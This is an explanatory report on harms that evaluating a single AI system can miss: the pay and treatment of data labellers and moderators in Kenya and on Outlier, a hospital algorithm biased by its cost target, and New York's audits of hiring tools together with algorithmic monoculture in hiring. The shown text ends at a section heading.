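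OpenAI wanted the labels to make its products safer. Developers can use labelled examples of abuse to train a detector, which can then stop a chatbot from repeating such text or remove it from later models' training data. To recognise the worst material, a detector needs examples of it, which someone has to read first. ChatGPT would therefore score better on a test for toxic answers partly because people in Nairobi had spent their shifts reading descriptions of abuse.

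The task required some exposure to abusive text, but it didn't determine the wage, the length of the shifts or the quality of the counselling. OpenAI could have had the same detector with better-paid labellers, and perhaps a better one, since tired people make mistakes. The toxicity test gave the developer no reason to look at how the workers were treated, though it didn't force anyone to treat them badly.

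Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. The labellers no longer had to work with explicit content, but most moved to other projects without the bonus they had received for it, and some lost their jobs.

### Why a contractor cannot easily pay more

Pay in this trade can be low without anyone deciding to exploit workers. A contractor that raises its price to pay workers more may lose its orders, as in the example of the ten contractors, and its profit may be too small to cover a raise. Suppose it earns 5% (an invented margin) on a rate of $12.50 an hour, or about 63 cents. If it raises wages by $1 an hour and the client's price stays the same, it loses about 37 cents an hour.

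The same raise adds 8% to the client's bill. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. An extra $2 an hour would have cost OpenAI about $32,000 and, ignoring tax, at least doubled the take-home pay that TIME reported. The contractor may be unable to afford a raise that would be a minor expense for its client.

Competition can also raise wages, because contractors short of labellers have to outbid one another. That pressure is weak where many people need work and the client can send the job to another country. The Kenyan technology site Tech-ish reported that Meta's moderation work had moved from Nairobi to Accra, Ghana. Large contractors also risk losing clients. OpenAI confirmed in June 2025 that it was phasing out its work with Scale AI, days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had already been winding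 the work down and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* points out that Kenya's AI outsourcing depends heavily on a few large American clients. A contractor with so few possible customers can hardly refuse their terms, but one of those customers could raise pay for hundreds of people by writing a minimum wage into a single contract. This makes the low pay closer to what McKeown calls avoidable injustice, since a few companies can foresee it and end it.

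### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and alleged violations of his rights. In March 2023 a group of moderators who were losing their jobs brought a second suit, which about 185 people eventually joined. Some of them told the Associated Press that they had watched horrific content for eight hours a day for 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month. That is about $2.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. Both companies defended their employment practices.

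The moderators accuse the companies of forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination, unlawful dismissal and harm to their mental health. They also say the dismissals were retaliation for Motaung's suit. Each wants a year's pay and 30 million shillings in damages, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. None of these accusations had gone to a full trial when the labour court last ruled in April 2026.

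Most of the rulings so far have dealt with whether and how the cases can proceed.

| Date | Ruling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The labour court refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's suit | Meta appeals and loses in 2024 |
| June 2023 | The labour court provisionally treats Meta as the main employer, calls the work hazardous and orders medical care | The Court of Appeal sets the orders aside in 2024 |
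| December 2023 | The labour court finds that Meta is not in contempt over unpaid moderators | The suits continue |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal allows both suits against Meta to go ahead | The suits return to the labour court |
| April 2026 | The labour court orders a Meta director and others to face cross-examination, and refuses to dismiss Motaung's amended claim | The parties await a hearing date |

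Meta's main argument was that it had no operations in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of users in the country and that Meta pays Kenya's tax on digital services. Outsourcing can separate control over a job from legal responsibility for it. If Meta sets the pace of the work but Kenyan courts can hold only Sama to account, a judge cannot easily make the company with the most power over the work change it.

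The June 2023 ruling came closest to a finding about the work itself. Justice Byram Ongaya concluded that moderation exposed people to a risk of mental illness and that they had apparently had access only to counsellors. He also noted that Kenya's safety rules list the occupational hazards for which workers must have medical examinations, but that the list did not really cover digital work. A factory inspector following the list could therefore have visited Sama and found no hazard that required an examination.

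The Court of Appeal set his orders aside because he had decided contested facts before a trial. It did not find that the work was safe, so whether the work is hazardous is still legally undecided, though Ongaya wrote that Sama itself had acknowledged the hazard.

The delay also harms the moderators, many of whom are migrants. Mutemi has warned that those who have to leave Kenya will find it much harder to pursue the case. The two sides tried mediation in 2023, but it collapsed after the moderators rejected an offer as too low, as DW reported in *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (2023). Others are still coming forward, including a group that accuses Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

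### The end of the contract and of Sama

Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but kept labelling data for Meta, including video from the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers and a Kenyan freelance journalist, Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama workers had watched explicit and apparently private footage from the glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months later (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026).

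On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi. It had tried and failed to keep its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran the company's Kenyan operations, said that in this industry "client programs evolve". Workers elsewhere who are thinking of talking to reporters will probably conclude that Meta dropped Sama because its workers had done so, though the timing doesn't prove it.

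In November 2026 Sama wrote to its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Sama blamed lawsuits, but it had also lost the client that supported a large part of its Nairobi office, so its explanation may be incomplete.

The liquidation makes it more important for the moderators to establish Meta's responsibility, because they may get little from Sama even if they win. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on technology in Africa, made a similar argument that month. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the organisation's view that the current outsourcing model leaves workers chasing a contractor. The organisation wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of the industry.

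### Outlier: work without an office

Outlier recruits people online, many of them highly educated, and has no equivalent of Sama's Nairobi office. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who lived in Brighton, England, and was about to start a PhD in literature. In December 2024, he wanted extra income and came across an advertisement for training language models.

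Outlier assigns work by project. A contractor typically takes a qualifying test and then receives tasks such as writing a difficult question or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Reviewers grade the results, and the grades affect who gets more work. Pay varies with the project, the skill and the country. When a project ends, the contractor waits for another, usually without pay. A former worker has sued Scale in California, alleging that the company wrongly treats these workers as independent contractors rather than employees.

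Some complaints are about what the tasks involve. Eastern Eye's *AI training under scrutiny as workers flag data scraping and ethical concerns* describes contractors who expected to improve AI models but say they were asked to collect material from social media and handle sensitive content. Contractors who object can turn a task down, but may not know whether they will be offered another.

Grading can also put workers under pressure that none of them can relieve alone. *Data Laws at Work*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, traces many harms of workplace software to systems that rate people against one another. If a platform offers its next project to the 20 highest-rated of 100 contractors, 80 will go without even if all 100 work harder. Each of those 80 sees only their own score, which may have improved, and cannot tell from it why they stopped getting work. The article argues that laws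 should restrict such practices, because requiring companies to disclose them would leave the competition in place.

In October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed complaints against Scale over the way Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers. *Why should big tech know what you're working on?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse Scale of spying on the people who train AI. Regulators will have to establish what Outlier records and whether the law allows it. Privacy law has a practical advantage over labour law here because the EU's data protection rules cover people whether or not they count as employees. Regulators can therefore examine the tracking without first settling that question, which has occupied Kenya's courts since 2022.

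Outlier's records may not show who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier. The buyers presumably want work that the platforms don't offer where they live, or offer there at a lower rate. If a developer published the countries in which its labellers held accounts, as transparency researchers have asked, the list could match the account records and still be wrong about where the workers are.

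### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Sama said in April 2026 that its teams had received living wages, full medical benefits and counselling from licensed practitioners. Some independent evidence suggests that its jobs helped people. In a randomised trial of Sama's training and job programme in Nairobi, published in 2021, the economists David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kyle Wahnschafft found that people who got both the training and a job referral later earned more than people who got neither. Critics who would simply shut such companies down have to take seriously both that result and the harm to workers who lose these jobs, as 1,108 people did in April.

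The trial compares having Sama's programme with not having it, so it can't show whether the same job could have paid more. That question matters if doubling wages would add only a small fraction to a client's bill. A worker can be better off with a bad job than with none and still have a fair complaint about the terms. The argument that workers chose the job is also weaker for someone who applied to be a call centre agent and learned in another country that the job was to watch footage of killings. And a wage higher than the local alternatives may not make up for years of insomnia after the contract ends.

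Surveys suggest that low pay and unpaid time are common well beyond Nairobi. Berg, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work*, surveyed 3,500 people in 75 countries for the International Labour Organization, recruiting them on five websites that offered small online tasks, including some data labelling. Median earnings in 2017 were $2.16 an hour once unpaid time was included, and for each paid hour people spent about 20 minutes on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks.

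*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) used computer logs because people may misremember their hours. The logs covered 3.8 million tasks and came from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage.

Both studies are older than ChatGPT, and expert work on Outlier can pay much more. But a higher hourly rate doesn't guarantee a living income. The union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Median pay was $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, which comes to about $22,600 a year if the work is steady all year. People with grievances are more likely to answer a union's survey, so these figures may be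 too low. No survey in this field can draw a random sample, because nobody has a full list of the workers.

### What brought the conditions to light

Reporters uncovered the OpenAI contracts and the smart-glasses footage because workers talked to them. Courts added sworn statements and internal documents such as Sama's induction slides. Courts can also compel a company to answer questions, as the labour court did when it summoned Meta's director in April 2026. Privacy complaints may similarly force Outlier to disclose information, if regulators demand its records.

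Workers' organisations have had a harder time. According to the Dutch research organisation SOMO, one crowdwork platform that Google used required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. SOMO also cites media reports that the contractor GlobalLogic fired people working on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. Workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services to Meta in Dublin, went on strike in January 2026. According to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, a court in Kenya has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. A union could learn about conditions while a contract is still running, which reporters and judges seldom do. TIME, for example, published its investigation eleven months after Sama had stopped working for OpenAI.

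A test of the finished model would have provided almost no evidence of how the labellers were treated. At most, the model's vocabulary might indicate where they learned English, but not what they earned. Rushed or exhausted workers might make errors in the data, which might slightly worsen the model's toxicity score, but the developer would most likely respond by ordering more labels. If the contractor caught the errors first by checking the work more strictly, the score would be good even though the workers were under more pressure.

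Reuel and colleagues found that developers' own reports seldom fill the gap. Yet OpenAI could have asked Sama for anonymised payslips months before it released ChatGPT.

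## A hospital algorithm whose audit uncovered unequal access to care

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited software that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help, and found that it reflected unequal access to medical care. Unlike the labellers' pay, this inequality could be detected by examining the system itself. Their paper in *Science*, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, is the strongest evidence that evaluating a single system can reveal a structural harm.

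### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients to find those who need one most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked the doctors of others in the top 45% to consider enrolling them.

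The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. Researchers call the quantity that a system learns to predict its target, or label. Here the target was cost, an easily measured proxy for how much care a patient needed, which the hospital wanted to know. The choice seemed reasonable because sicker people usually get more treatment, which costs more, and because one purpose of the programme was to save money.

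The proxy fails when one group gets less treatment for the same illness. Suppose that a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but only $1,200 on patients in group B, who find it harder to take time off work to see a doctor. The software predicts next year's cost perfectly for six patients, and the programme has three places. (The figures are invented.)

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by conditions |
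|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| A3 | 3 | $6,000 | $6,000 | No | No |
| B1 | 6 | $7,200 | $7,200 | Yes | Yes |
| B2 | 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 | No | Yes |
| B3 | 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | No | No |

Every prediction is right to the dollar, yet A2 gets a place ahead of B2, who is sicker. A3 and B2 have the same score, although A3 has three conditions and B2 has five. Better prediction cannot fix this. If the health system spent the same amount per condition on both groups, ranking by cost would pick the right three people. The problem comes from unequal care combined with the use of spending as a measure of need.

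### What the audit compared

The team worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance. For each year, the team could see a patient's score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and the patient's later costs and health.

The audit first compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally sick. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

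These measures of health also depend somewhat on access to care, since a condition is counted only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year versus 4.94) and more emergency visits. Some of their illness was presumably missing from the records, so the real gap in health may have been wider.

Obermeyer and colleagues then checked the software's scores against cost, which it was designed to predict, and found that Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

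The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. Less of the money went on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late. The team couldn't tell why from the records, but pointed to earlier research on obstacles such as transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they had a Black doctor.

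To estimate how much this affected selection, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This widely quoted figure probably overstates what a working replacement could do. The swaps ran in only one direction, whereas a ranking by illness would also admit very sick white patients from below the cut-off. The simulation also used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance. In a more realistic second experiment, the team trained three new predictors that differed only in what they were trained to predict, and examined the top 3% of patients that each one picked.

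| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict patients' health conditions instead of their costs almost doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new version was better at identifying sick patients, though worse at identifying expensive ones.

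The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### Why other tests would have passed it

The industry judged the software by how accurately it predicted cost, and a test on that measure would have shown little wrong. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used tools, including this one, in that way.

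Comparing selection rates, as New York City's audits of hiring software do, would also have missed the problem. Black patients were sicker, so the software should have selected even more of them than it did. But they were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, which means the software already selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor looking for equal rates might even have suspected bias against white patients.

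The audit succeeded partly because the hospital kept records of illness as well as spending, so the team could measure need separately from cost, the algorithm's target. The team could also see the algorithm's scores, inputs and target. Outsiders who see only a system's decisions can often document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. Even with this access, someone still had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict, and good accuracy figures give no reason to do so.

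The evidence about causes is uneven. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the algorithm's prediction target and showed that the choice of target produced much of the bias in selection. They measured the gap in spending on care but relied on other researchers' work to explain it. The findings came too late for most of the patients in the data, who had needed help four to six years before publication. The manufacturer could have found the problem earlier, since it later repeated the analysis on its own records.

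### What a new target repaired

The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the study. The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The team and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They hoped to include further improvements in a future version. NIHCM, the research foundation that funded the study, reported that the team also offered free help removing bias from other health care algorithms.

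The 84% measures how much fairer the ranking became. The programme may narrow the gap for people who get in, but care outside it could remain as unequal as before. In the invented example, a new target gives B2 a place, but the health system still spends $1,200 per condition on B3. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses the software and warns that in some settings an algorithmic fix would "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". A hospital could make this mistake by checking only whether patients with equal scores are now equally ill. The $1,801 difference in spending is more useful for improving access, and a hospital could track it whether or not it uses software to rank patients.

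### Audits since 2019

*A Bias Evaluation Checklist for Predictive Models and Its Pilot Application* (2022) includes the study's central question for auditors, which is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It uses the cost example to explain why this matters. A checklist still depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that the field had no agreed quantitative method for routine checks of deployed models.

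A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tried to reduce the amount of data such checks need. Its method, AEquity, takes a small sample with equal numbers of Black and white patients and labels each patient by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It then compares results by race and level of risk to see which of these targets is most distorted. The study applied this method to the cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. An auditor could therefore look for a bad target without a huge dataset, but somebody would first have to think of a better target and find records of it.

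Medical societies have removed race from some clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity in Clinical Decision Making* gives the example of an American Thoracic Society panel that decided in 2023 against using race to interpret lung tests. These changes address a different problem, since the hospital software had never used race.

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI-assisted decisions on whether to approve treatments in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denials. The public learned of the government's checks on these suppliers through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Texas figures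 don't compare groups of patients, so they can't show whether wrongful refusals affected one group more than others.

### American rules in 2026

The main federal rule on biased clinical software comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. A 2024 regulation applies that ban to "patient care decision support tools". The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that covered organisations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use these tools. This duty applies to users such as hospitals, which seldom build the software.

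A federal court has since struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that the core protections remained in effect, and the duty on decision tools appears to still be in force.

A second change may matter more for software like that in the 2019 study. In July 2026 HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Those regulations had covered conduct that was discriminatory in effect as well as in purpose, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers. The hospital software had such an effect, and the study offers no evidence that anyone intended it. Section 1557 has its own regulations, but a hospital might now argue that they too require action only against intentional discrimination.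 If regulators accepted that argument, the duty to look for biased tools would not cover a case like this one.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, including the data behind it, its known risks and how they validated it. The HTI-5 rule removes this requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks from 28 December 2026. The federal office responsible for health IT (ONC) argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that developers will have more time to support what hospitals and doctors need.

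The office is probably right about clinicians, who have little time to read technical documents while seeing a patient. But Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the rule replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. Those staff could have learned from a disclosure that a tool predicted cost, though excellent accuracy figures in the same document might have reassured them.

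The office also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and for the nondiscrimination rule. Many of these tools fall outside device review, leaving only the nondiscrimination rule. Under that rule, hospitals are expected to find biased tools, but HTI-5 removes information that would help them do so. A hospital can still demand the same information in its purchasing contract, but a small one may have little leverage over a large supplier.

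## Hiring software: New York's bias audits and rejection by every employer

Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed a yearly audit of certain hiring tools, in which an independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. This kind of comparison would not have revealed the problem in the hospital software, but it makes more sense in hiring, where American discrimination guidelines have used it since the 1970s. However, each audit examines one tool, while job seekers generally apply to several employers, and many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors. Someone whom one vendor's software rates poorly may be rejected by every employer that uses it, and no audit would show this.

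### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must also substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement, according to Jones Day's *New York City Releases Final Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The city's rules define this narrowly, and the law firm Proskauer concludes that they probably cover a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most important one. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can therefore argue that its software falls outside the law.

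The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows the use of a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

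impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 400 of 500 white applicants (80%) and 216 of 300 Black applicants (72%), the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.9. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The payroll company ADP TotalSource (2026) explains that auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's numbers.

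According to the National Law Review, the employer publishes the ratios along with the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so might attract a lawsuit. Under the four-fifths rule, federal guidelines treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The audits do not have to cover age or disability.

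*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, points out that the rules do not settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the required metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They run an auditing firm and have built software for these audits, so they have first-hand knowledge of the work but also a commercial interest in it.

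### Few audits and little enforcement

Hardly any employers seem to publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 of them (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

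In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published his findings on the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Applicants, too, can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

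DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has committed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still pointed to gaps in enforcement in August 2026. They also describe a different approach in Illinois. Since January 2026, that state has specifically prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use. Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure bias, publish the results and notify candidates, and leaves the prohibition of discrimination to other laws.

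### Differences that disappear in a pooled audit

The calculation itself has a weakness that better enforcement would not fix. The city lets a vendor pool data from several employers for an audit. Pooling can hide discrimination in particular jobs. A tool might select 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for one job, and do the reverse for another. Each job then has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.

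The company pymetrics screened job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. The model then recommended applicants who played the games similarly to those employees.

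Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An auditor using only that figure would have found no breach of the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

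Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures that raised no concern. External researchers paid by the company had inspected seven models and found that it constrained them during training to avoid such disparities. The new study doesn't necessarily contradict these findings, because the people who later apply for a job may differ from those in the training data, and seven models are a small sample of the hundreds in use. Only about 40% of applicants in the new study reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the disparities, partly because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants gave their race.

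Measuring each position separately would be an easy way to improve New York's audits, but it would still not show what happens to one person who applies to many employers.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose five employers each select 80% of applicants from group A and 72% from group B, so each publishes an impact ratio of 0.9. Every applicant applies to all five.

If the five employers decide independently within each group, each employer has a 20% chance of rejecting an applicant from group A and a 28% chance of rejecting one from group B. The chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, for group A and 0.28⁵, or about 0.17%, for group B. If all five use one identical model, they all reject the same 20% of group A and 28% of group B.

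| How the five employers screen | Impact ratio in each audit | Group A rejected by all five | Group B rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent judgements | 0.9 | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| Three share one model, two share another, and the models err independently | 0.9 | 4% | 7.8% |
| All five share one model | 0.9 | 20% | 28% |

Out of 10,000 people in group B, all five employers reject about 17 in the first case and 2,800 in the last. The five audits are identical in both cases because each contains only one employer's selection rates. Members of group B also pass an average of 3.6 of the five screenings in both cases, but under a single model 72% of them pass all five and the rest pass none.

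Researchers call the last arrangement an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can lead to outcome homogenisation, where the same people get the same bad result from many decision-makers. This harm is partly separate from discrimination between groups. When the employers decide independently, members of group B are more than five times as likely as members of group A to be rejected by all five, but almost nobody is. When the employers share one model, members of group B are only 1.4 times as likely to be rejected by all five, but more than a quarter of them are. An auditor who added rejection by all five to the table but compared only the ratios might think the shared model fairer.

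Real hiring falls between these extremes. Some people are unsuited to all five jobs, and sensible employers would reject them independently. On the other hand, a vendor may train a separate model for each customer, as pymetrics usually did. How often outcomes coincide therefore has to be measured.

### Evidence that systems fail the same people

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that shared software can also be bad for employers. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then take turns hiring the highest-ranked person still available.

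If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second must take the second name on the list, but if each uses its own recruiter, the second firm often still gets its own first choice, based on fresh information. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain assumptions about errors in the rankings, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though the two firms together hire weaker people than they would with recruiters. A test at either firm would show that the algorithm improved its hiring.

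The model assumes an identical algorithm, which is rarer than algorithms that share training data or an underlying model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested both kinds of sharing in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), using standard fairness datasets. They compared how often several systems all failed the same person with how often this would happen by chance. Sharing training data reliably increased these joint failures, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

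Commercial systems have the same problem outside hiring. In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues studied systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. Some users got a wrong result from every system available. When one system improved over time, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly. A developer could therefore report progress that did little for the people every system got wrong.

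Employers who screen applications with large language models from different suppliers may not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on two sets of benchmark results and a CV-screening task. On one benchmark, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors when they came from different companies. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the study. If the pattern holds, two of them would both be wrong less often, but when they were, they would be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

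The pymetrics records are the first large dataset on deployed hiring algorithms that follows the same applicants across employers. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. This is a rough estimate, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and also found that significantly more applicants were rejected everywhere than chance would produce. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected by all ten.

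Identical models explain little of this. Different companies shared 42 models, but the same model scored very few applicants twice. A more likely reason is that pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Different models gave similar weight to the same results, so one poor performance could count against an applicant throughout that period.

Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, whether or not they had applied for the jobs, a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, although many had received none for the jobs they had actually applied for.

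People can't apply for every job, however. In a second simulation, applicants applied only for jobs that had attracted similar applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. Applicants who are recommended must also still get past a human recruiter.

### Would human recruiters be any better?

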